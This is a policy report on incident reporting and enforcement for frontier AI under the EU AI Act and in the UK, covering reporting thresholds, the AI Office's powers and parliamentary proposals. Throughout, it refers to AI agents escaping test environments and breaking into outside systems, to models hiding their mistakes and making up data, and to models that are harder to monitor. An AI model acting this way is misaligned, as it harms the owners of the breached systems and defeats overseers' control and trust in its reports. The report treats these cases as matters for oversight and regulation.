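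Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face break-in, the strongest of the three cases. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the break-in was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta find it unclear whether OpenAI had to report it, reasoning that the break-in led to no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no breach of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property.

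Whether a serious cyberattack must be reported depends largely on how much weight the Code and the Commission's guidelines carry. If they are taken into account, the attack itself is enough. Otherwise, someone has to show that it led to one of the four harms on the Act's list. When the damage is to computer systems and data, "serious harm to property" is the most likely to apply.

Small changes to the facts could also change the answer, which supports Bastians and Herbosch's warning about future cases. Suppose an agent escapes from a test, gets into a company's network, looks around for a few minutes and leaves without copying or damaging anything. Its developer has lost control of it, as in the Hugging Face case, but the company has suffered almost no harm. The developer probably has nothing to report under the Act's definition, and it can argue that the breach was not serious under the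 Code.

The outcome may therefore depend on luck, since the developer did not choose where the agent went or what it found there. The agent might have reached patient records on a hospital's network or pump controls on a water company's. Regulators would want to hear about a harmless incident because the next one might cause harm.

### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

All these arguments depend on the Act applying to a model before its release. Whether it does is a central question in the AI Office's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

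The Commission holds that providers' obligations begin before a model is released. It told Soares that they apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large collection of text. Parts of the Act support this reading. The duty to notify the Commission can arise during training, and Article 55 covers risks from a model's development. These provisions would make little sense if duties began only on release.

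The opposing view is based on the Act being product law, as Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it to Soares. The main concepts of product law, he said, include placing a product on the market and putting it into service. A developer has done neither with a model still in its laboratory. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to such models, and thinks that using them before release "raises complex interpretive questions".

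Critics of the Commission's view can also cite Article 2(8), which explicitly exempts research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before they enter the market or go into service. According to Constantin, lawyers say this exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. If an agent breaks into a company's servers during a test that the developer meant to keep inside the laboratory, the accident does not fit this definition well, even though the agent acted in the real world.

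The Commission's reading is reasonably strong for a model that is later released. The company becomes a provider no later than release, and its duties can then cover the model's whole history, including anything that went wrong in testing. But serious incident reports are urgent. If the duty began only at release, the company could wait months to report an accident, and it might never have to report one if the model performed so badly in testing that it was never released.

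The Act is even harder to apply to models that a company never intends to release. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš argues that the Act may still apply to models kept in-house, and that companies cannot assume it doesn't. Recital 97 partly supports this view, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

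If several models were involved in an incident and one of them was already on sale in the EU, the AI Office could try to base the reporting duty on that model. This would sometimes avoid the argument about unreleased models, but whether an incident had to be reported would again depend on chance.

OpenAI's decision to report the Hugging Face break-in leaves the legal question open, because a cautious company may report without accepting that it has to. Only the EU's Court of Justice could give a binding answer. The question matters because developers usually discover what a new model can do during testing. On the narrower reading, the AI Office could not demand any information about accidents during testing and would depend on what companies volunteered.

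Even on the narrow reading, an escape can trigger other laws. For example, if an agent gets into a database of personal information, the hacked organisation may have to notify its data protection authority, though it may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

### OpenAI's own reporting framework

On 16 September, five days after the RubyGems case became public, OpenAI announced a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment in its models. Misalignment means a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out which examples the company will report, how it will decide on disclosure and what each report will include.

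The framework covers behaviour including new ways for models to act without authorisation or coordinate with other models (AsiaOne, *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behaviour, to track model misalignment regularly*, 2026). OpenAI published six reports with it, all on behaviour it had seen in the previous six months. This behaviour included models hiding their mistakes and making up data (Constantin, *Not solved*, 2026).

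The framework's main difference from the legal duty is that OpenAI reports this behaviour even if it has not hurt anyone. Inventing data in a test would rarely cause one of the Act's four harms, but it can reveal a weakness that matters later, when people trust the model with more important work. The framework seems to be meant for behaviour like that in the DseWiki case, which Hennis could not fit into the Act's definition.

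The framework is also narrower than the Act in that it deals only with misalignment. If a criminal used an OpenAI model to shut down a power station, the company might have to report a serious incident within two days under the Code. But a model that did exactly what the criminal asked would not necessarily be misaligned.

OpenAI's reports are public, so researchers and rival developers can learn from them, while Article 55 reports go to the authorities, who may need details that the company could not safely publish. OpenAI set the timetable in its framework, which Euractiv describes as a way to speed up reporting, but the company can change that timetable and decides which cases qualify. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act's reporting duty, but it cannot fine OpenAI for departing from a voluntary framework.

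OpenAI could use the framework to prepare for its legal duty to report, because staff who investigate strange behaviour early are more likely to notice when it has caused serious harm, and can then report it in time. But publishing a case under the framework would not replace a report to the AI Office, which needs to hear about corrective measures directly from the company. Regnier said on 7 September that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned.

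### Proposals for a clearer threshold

Lawmakers had few examples to follow when they wrote these rules. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The paper found that researchers had proposed various reporting systems, some with conflicting aims, and that nobody had comprehensively analysed when each design was suitable.

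Newer American laws have not solved the problem, because shorter deadlines make little difference if a company can reasonably decide that an incident falls below the reporting threshold. California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, using essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met that definition.

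In the EU, the simplest remedy would be for the Commission to issue guidance on Article 55 with worked examples, as it has begun to do for high-risk systems. The guidance could state whether unauthorised access to an outside computer counts as a serious incident in itself, and whether it matters if the model was still in testing. Companies would then have less room to interpret the duty in their own favour. But guidance cannot add a harm to the Act's list, so a company that disagreed could still go to court. The MEP Brando Benifei told Soares that Europe needs clearer rules to discourage irresponsible conduct, backed by enforcement and dissuasive fines. Adding loss of control or serious cyberattacks to Article 3(49) would be more binding than guidance, but would require another amendment to the Act.

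### Reporting near misses

Another proposal is to collect information about incidents below the threshold. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) uses DseWiki to argue for this. The Code already contains part of such a system. Hennis finds that the Code mentions near misses in three places, while the Act never mentions them. Signatories must consider near misses when they look for systemic risks, and a near miss can also oblige a company to reassess its Safety and Security Framework or update a Model Report.

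The Code expects companies to track near misses, but it does not require a separate report on each one. The AI Office might first read about an escape in an updated Model Report, weeks or months later, and only if the company decided that the escape changed its assessment of the risks. A short notice sent soon after every escape would let officials compare companies and notice when similar accidents become more common.

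Developers run enormous numbers of tests, and their agents often attempt things they should not. If a wider duty covered every attempt, the AI Office's small safety unit would receive more notices than it could read, and companies might stop looking closely for problems to avoid the paperwork. A workable rule would probably need a clear threshold, such as an agent reaching a computer that its developer had not authorised it to use. Some version of that threshold would cover the Hugging Face, RubyGems and DseWiki cases, although to cover DseWiki it would have to include agents that may read a site but post on it without permission.

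A near-miss report could also carry lighter consequences than a serious incident report. Companies have a reason to hide mistakes that nobody else has noticed, and the RubyGems incident became public only through outside researchers. Promising not to fine companies for what they disclose in an honest near-miss report might persuade them to come forward, although officials would still need to act if a report revealed a serious breach of the Act. British ministers have also asked developers to report incidents quickly, but they too would have to decide whether an escape that harms nobody counts as an incident.

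## How does the EU check and enforce disclosure?

The European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, test the model, order changes to it and fine the provider. Officials can start with a letter and go further if the answer does not satisfy them. In the first four months of enforcement, the Commission sent several rounds of questions. By 6 December 2026, it had not announced any model evaluations under these powers, formal proceedings or fines.

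### Requesting documents (Article 91)

The Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A provider's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send.

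A formal request can be useful even when the AI Office already has some of the information. Signatories of the Code of Practice submit Model Reports without a request, and OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the summer's incidents. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a formal request. It is less clear whether it could do so for a misleading document that the company sent unasked, because the Act's rule on fines mentions misleading information alongside unanswered Article 91 requests.

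### Evaluating the model (Article 92)

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the provider's answers are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. Evaluation is the only one of the four powers that lets officials check a developer's test results themselves.

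Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, European Commission officials can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and for the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. They can have as much access as the developer's own employees. They can also order the developer to switch off logging of their activity, since it could otherwise see which dangerous capabilities the testers were looking for and prepare its defence.

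When choosing experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but may leave few candidates, because people often gain experience of testing frontier models by working with the developers. The Commission can appoint members of the Act's Scientific Panel without a public call.

### Ordering changes, withdrawal or recall (Article 93)

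The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 93* allows three kinds of measure. The Commission can:

- tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, for example by publishing a missing summary of training content or appointing a representative in the EU;
- require it to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk;
- make it restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it.

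The article calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

The Commission's power to order compliance does not cover Article 55, which sets additional duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission therefore cannot use this power to make a company file an overdue serious incident report, but it can demand the same facts under Article 91 and fine the company for the missing report. This gap matters more for cybersecurity, where officials want the company to change its practices, not just explain them.

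Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Such a settlement could fix a problem quickly, but the public might never learn whether the provider had broken the law.

In urgent cases, the European Commission's implementing regulation also lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the company has infringed the Act, together with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures are the closest the rules come to a power to block a release. A company would probably challenge such an order in court,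 because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures.

### Fines (Article 101)

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on models. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 101*, the failures of disclosure that can lead to a fine include:

- not preparing the required documentation, not informing downstream providers, not publishing the summary of training content, or not reporting a serious incident;
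- not answering a request for documents or information;
- giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation.

To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the AI Act. Departing from the Code of Practice is not grounds for a fine, because the Code is voluntary, but the Commission must consider commitments made under the Code when it sets the amount.

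The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

This is more than €15 million, so the ceiling is €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million:

0.03 × €100 million = €3 million

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The fixed amount applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. Above €500 million, the maximum for a fast-growing developer is less than 3% of its current turnover because the calculation uses the previous year's figure.

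Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* estimates the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. It also describes a lower maximum, of 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that fail to answer requests or refuse access. Article 101 has no such lower tier, so a company can be fined as much for a misleading answer as for breaching the underlying duty.

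Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages. The company can see the evidence, but normally only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts get the unredacted file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation, including a request for information, restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years. A company that has answered the AI Office's questions and heard nothing for two years could therefore still be fined.

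### The first requests, August and September 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Two days later, Euractiv published an interview about them with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, described two sets of questions.

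| | Safety and security | Copyright and training content |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Some developers of the most advanced models | Developers that had not published a summary of their training content, or had not answered informal questions about copyright |
| Subjects | Protection of models and physical infrastructure against theft, access for outside evaluators, the use made of outsiders' safety recommendations, and monitoring after release | How the company complies with EU copyright rules |

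Virkkunen said the security questions were about how developers would stop people or AI from stealing a model. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

Reports differ on which requests went to "more than 30" recipients. Euractiv says that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, while TIC's en la Web and Cornelißen apply the figure to all the requests. Euractiv's account is more precise and comes from the interview with Virkkunen. If it is right, the figure gives little indication of how many frontier developers had to explain their safety practices.

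The Commission did not name the companies that received formal requests. It confirmed that it was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity risks but would not say whether either had received one, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them for months. A company could therefore have been left out because it was cooperating well.

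### What a "simple" request obliges a company to do

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can ignore a request with that label without being fined, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Article 91 of the AI Act does not include a voluntary type of request. The provider must supply what the Commission asks for, and the Commission can fine it under Article 101 if it fails to comply.

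Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores both. But nothing in Article 101 requires a second request before a fine.

The company must answer the request completely and accurately by the deadline. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. Officials need a separate decision to get access to the model for an evaluation. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to decide in advance who will handle a request, and to have lawyers and other staff check the answer, because a careless mistake could lead to a fine.

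### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for answers about the break-ins by their AI agents. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported the requests on 12 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Virkkunen discussed them at a summit in Dublin soon afterwards and said that the Commission stood ready "to take all necessary steps" to ensure that companies followed the Act. Euronews called the cases the first test of enforcement.

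In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, its questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the companies' response, and reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. If developers are losing the ability to see what their models are doing, their future incident reports and risk assessments will be less reliable, however honest the companies are.

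OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission's requests for information. On 4 December, Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

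According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That case would depend on whether the Act covers models still in testing, which is unsettled. A case about an incomplete or misleading answer might be easier to prove, because the Commission would only have to compare the reply with the facts. But a company could argue that the Act gave officials no right to ask about an unreleased model.

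### Whistleblowers, complaints and the Scientific Panel

The AI Office also needs information from people who have no reason to protect the developer. It has four main sources.

**The whistleblower tool**, which the Commission launched in late November 2025, is open to people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can send documents anonymously in any EU language. Officials can ask them further questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A whistleblower could tell the Office about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, or about test results missing from a Model Report.

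Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected these whistleblowers against retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). But most frontier developers have their headquarters and much of their staff outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels but may find it hard to enforce this protection against an American employer.

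**The complaint tool** lets any person or organisation complain about AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose maker also developed the underlying model. Complainants must give their names and the country where the problem occurred, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*.

**The complaint channel for downstream providers** covers breaches involving the models themselves, including failure to report a serious incident. A complainant must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give reasons for the complaint, and the European Commission encourages it to attach evidence. The Commission keeps complaints confidential but does not accept anonymous ones. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings and the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must let the complainant comment before deciding to close the proceedings.

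Customers who depend on a model could be reluctant to complain about it under their own names. The channels also leave out some likely critics. For example, a journalist who suspects that a summary of training content is false has neither a professional connection to the provider nor a product built on its model. The journalist could still write to the Office, but none of these channels is meant for that complaint.

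**The Scientific Panel** can send the Office a formal warning about a systemic risk, called a "qualified alert", which can lead to an evaluation. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if the panel needs it for its own work. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to score companies' safety policies in 2023. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission.

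### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

Stan's figure of 36 people in late July was for the unit that would evaluate frontier models. Pisonero Hernández's figure of more than 40, which came from Virkkunen, covered everyone working on AI safety, so the two may be consistent. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, although it has no law to enforce.

The unit handles Frameworks and Model Reports from every signatory with a systemic-risk model, incident reports, and the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Other staff probably deal with most copyright questions. Even so, thoroughly testing one frontier model could occupy much of a 36-person unit for weeks, and a developer may release several models a year, so the Office would have to choose its cases carefully.

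The Commission can get some outside help. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises it on testing as Lead Scientific Adviser. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports it and by 10 September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model before the Commission could compel the company to provide access. The Commission could learn a good deal from ENISA's tests about the models' hacking skills, but less about whether a company's report on biological risks is accurate.

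### Is the Office too weak?

Critics want the Commission to use more of its powers. In the open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to support full enforcement. They want the Commission's requests for information to lead, if necessary, to evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Four months of letters from the Commission have not changed that, because companies respond with more statements of their own.

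The law also gives the Commission weaker tools for models than for some finished AI systems. The 2026 amendments allowed it to carry out inspections and impose periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that these powers cover systems built on the same company's model and AI that forms part of very large online platforms. Articles 91 to 93 contain no equivalent inspection power for models. Lawfare points out that the maximum fine for model providers is also lower than under the EU's law on online platforms (6% of turnover) or its data protection law (4%).

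Regnier replied for the Commission on 11 September that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. Losing the European market could cost a developer far more than a fine, but a recall would also disrupt European companies that had built products on the model, so the Commission would have good reason to hesitate.

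Officials also defend their preference for talking to developers first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where these are not enough. The Office held such dialogues throughout the year before enforcement began. They can cover technical details that are hard to anticipate in a formal request, and engineers may speak more freely when nobody is preparing a case against their employer.

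The evidence on whether this works is mixed. The duty to publish summaries of training content is the easiest to check from outside, because the summaries have to be public. A year after the duty began to apply, Euractiv found that many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none at all, and the Office had to send formal letters to companies that had ignored informal questions. This suggests that dialogue alone does not persuade reluctant companies, but it is weaker evidence about developers that were already cooperating. The Office found the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and asked for more, as its stated policy requires. It has not yet had to decide what to do if the formal answers are insufficient too.

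## What does the United Kingdom require by law?

No UK statute specifically requires frontier developers to disclose anything about the safety or capabilities of their models. A company can release a model in Britain without notifying the government, publishing a test result or reporting an accident during testing. Several regulators can demand information from AI companies under general laws, but only for other purposes, such as protecting personal data. In 2024, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it has not introduced them.

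### What existing regulators can ask for

| Regulator | Main laws | What it can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Online Safety Act 2023 | Information on how an online service deals with illegal content and content harmful to children, including demonstrations of its algorithms | Covers certain online services, not models |
| The data protection regulator | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Documents, answers and inspections that show how a company handles personal data | Covers only personal data |
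| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Enterprise Act 2002 and Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Information on mergers, markets and the conduct of the largest digital companies | Covers only competition and consumer protection |

These powers can be strong where they apply. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher. The data protection regulator can fine up to 4% or £17.5 million, again whichever is higher. Both percentages exceed the 3% maximum for model providers under the EU AI Act. Both regulators can also act against foreign companies that serve people in the UK.

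However, each regulator's purpose limits how it can use these powers. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It could do so because X is a social network. Ofcom can ask such a service how it stops its chatbot from producing illegal images, but not whether the company's next model can escape from a test environment. As Parliament passed it, the Online Safety Act did not cover some chatbots, because they neither search the web nor let users share content with each other. Ministers said in February 2026 that they would close this gap for illegal content.

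Data protection law comes closest to a duty to report AI incidents. An organisation must usually tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach. If an AI agent copied patient records from a British hospital, the hospital would have to report the breach, but the agent's developer might not have to report anything. If the agent broke into the hospital's systems but did not compromise any personal data, this duty would not apply.

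The CMA's newer powers apply to companies it has designated as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity. It designated Google for online search in October 2025, so it can ask how Google's AI summaries affect publishers and rivals. It has no competition-related reason to ask for Google's tests of whether its AI could help people make biological weapons.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) describes the law on AI as "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates their work. The committee also found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though these organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to identify the risks. A disclosure duty on developers would address part of this problem, because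 a hospital or council could judge a product better if it knew how the underlying model had performed in tests.

### Copyright and training data

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 does not require AI developers to disclose which copyright works they used in training. While Parliament was debating the bill, the House of Lords voted several times to add this requirement, which would have made the Act Britain's first disclosure law for AI developers. The government opposed the change, and the House of Commons removed it each time. The final Act instead required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI by March 2026. The report had to consider how developers might disclose their use of copyright works.

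British rights holders therefore have no domestic equivalent of the EU's public summary of training content, although they can read the EU's summaries. The lack of a domestic equivalent makes it harder for them to enforce the rights they already have. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the photo agency claimed that the developer had copied its pictures to train an image generator. Getty dropped that part of its claim after accepting that it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

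At Labour's conference in autumn 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued against a new AI law on the grounds that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. He said there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but it can lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed. Narayan's argument also does little to address disclosure, because British customers mostly use models trained abroad.

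### The bill that never came

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. After Labour won, the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's planned laws, said ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation but did not list an AI bill. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would come within a year, turn the companies' voluntary agreements into legal obligations and make AISI independent of ministers.

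The plan slipped twice in 2025. In February the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the new Trump administration, which opposed strict regulation. In June it reported that Kyle now intended to introduce a more comprehensive bill, also covering copyright, in the next session of Parliament. Adding copyright tied a narrow measure on a few developers to a much wider dispute between technology companies and the creative industries.

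The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, one peer complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity across the economy but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer attributed this to Britain's fear of impeding growth and its view of Europe as a warning. The comprehensive bill had therefore lapsed before Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer.

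Burnham's government inherited the question just as the incidents at OpenAI became public. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the break-in at Hugging Face. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether the minister thought them adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Burnham chose to concentrate on an international agreement. At the Labour conference he promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies and to develop a new global code.

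### *Guardrails for growth*

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, makes the most detailed case for a British law. The committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, has eleven MPs from three parties, including seven from Labour. It began its inquiry on 13 October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond to that evidence, followed by AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

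The MPs concluded that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps. Five of these concern disclosure directly: access to models, verification of safety claims, evidence before release, incident reporting and whistleblowers. The others are:

- definitions of unacceptable harm and risk;
- controls on training, containment and internal use;
- powers to restrict or halt deployment;
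- safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as the publication of a model's weights;
- liability and compensation.

The report argues that government, accountable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk. The report's proposal would be difficult to carry out. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that there is still disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

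#### Access to models

AISI has no statutory power to obtain a model. The committee praises its work but finds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 supports this finding, because the company did not give the model to AISI first. According to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, ministers then spent weeks negotiating with developers and the US government "to retain access". By that date, AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

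To close the gap, Parliament would have to give AISI or another body a legal right to test models. It would also have to settle details that the voluntary agreements leave open, such as how early a company must provide a model and which safeguards it must switch off. AISI could lose the willing help of developers' engineers if it became the enforcer, so Parliament might prefer to give the legal power to a separate regulator, with AISI as its technical adviser.

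#### Independent verification

A right to test a finished model would not let officials check everything a company says about it, such as how much computation the company used, whether it ran all the tests it described, or how it contains a model that only its own staff use. The committee therefore treats the lack of independent verification as a separate gap.

The government broadly agrees with this criticism. The minister accepted in his written statement that Britain cannot rely solely on developers to assess their own risks, and promised to explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help verify companies' claims. At the parliamentary hearing on 30 November that Byrne transcribed, Burnham suggested that independent experts could be "embedded within the AI labs". So far these are proposals, and neither gives anyone a legal right to enter a laboratory or inspect its records.

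#### Safety evidence before release

The committee also criticises the lack of safety evidence before release. A developer may write a thorough system card, but nobody in Britain can require one or decide what it should contain.

The committee lists the power to restrict or halt deployment separately from the duty to submit evidence, so Parliament could adopt one without the other. Under the duty alone, a company would file its case for releasing a model, much as signatories of the EU Code do, and could proceed without waiting for approval. This would burden companies less than licensing, but officials could do little except object if they found the evidence unconvincing.

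#### Incident reporting

UK law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents. The committee points out that AI agents have broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards, and finds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose such events. The EU's AI Office receives reports of serious incidents but does not have to share them with the UK government, so British ministers could still learn of an accident from the news.

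#### Whistleblowers

The committee finds that whistleblowers have too little protection. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, workers in Britain can challenge dismissal or mistreatment if they reveal certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, dangers to health and safety, and breaches of a legal obligation. The law makes it easier for them to go to a regulator than to the press.

Whistleblower protection works less well for frontier AI. If no law requires a company to run safety tests, an employee who reveals that it skipped them has not exposed a breach of any duty to test. The employee would have to show a reasonable belief in some other wrongdoing, such as a danger to people's safety, and would have no dedicated AI regulator to approach. A disclosure duty would also help whistleblowers, because hiding a test result or an incident could itself break the law.

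### The committee's wider plan

The committee does not think one law can solve all these problems. It suggests five approaches that could work together: targeted legislation against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It wants the government to explain in a published strategy how existing and new laws would fit together.

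A duty to prevent harm would go further than disclosure. Britain already uses this kind of duty for workplace safety, where employers must do what is reasonably practicable to protect people and work out most of the details themselves. Such a duty can adapt to new technology more easily than a list of required tests. But it would still need disclosure rules, because a regulator cannot tell whether a developer took reasonable precautions without knowing what the developer knew.

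The committee argues that safety rules can increase the use of AI, because people will not adopt AI that they do not trust. This is plausible for hospitals, banks and public bodies, which need assurances before they buy. The committee also cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, but these estimates do not measure how much a disclosure law would increase adoption.

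By convention the government has two months to answer a select committee's report, so its formal reply is due around 18 January 2027. Burnham came closest to giving an early response on 30 November, twelve days after the report came out, when his evidence set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Byrne welcomed them as similar to the committee's own. However, Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" and did not commit to putting them into British law.

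### The October measures and the cyber bill

The government's most concrete step towards mandatory reporting concerns cybersecurity. On 12 October it said it would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, and the wider rules it is part of. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says ministers would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The announcement covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks.

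The bill updates rules from 2018 for organisations that provide essential services, such as energy, drinking water and healthcare. It also extends the rules to data centres and companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The version the government introduced in November 2025 required these organisations to give first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. It also let regulators designate "critical suppliers", whose failure could disrupt an essential service.

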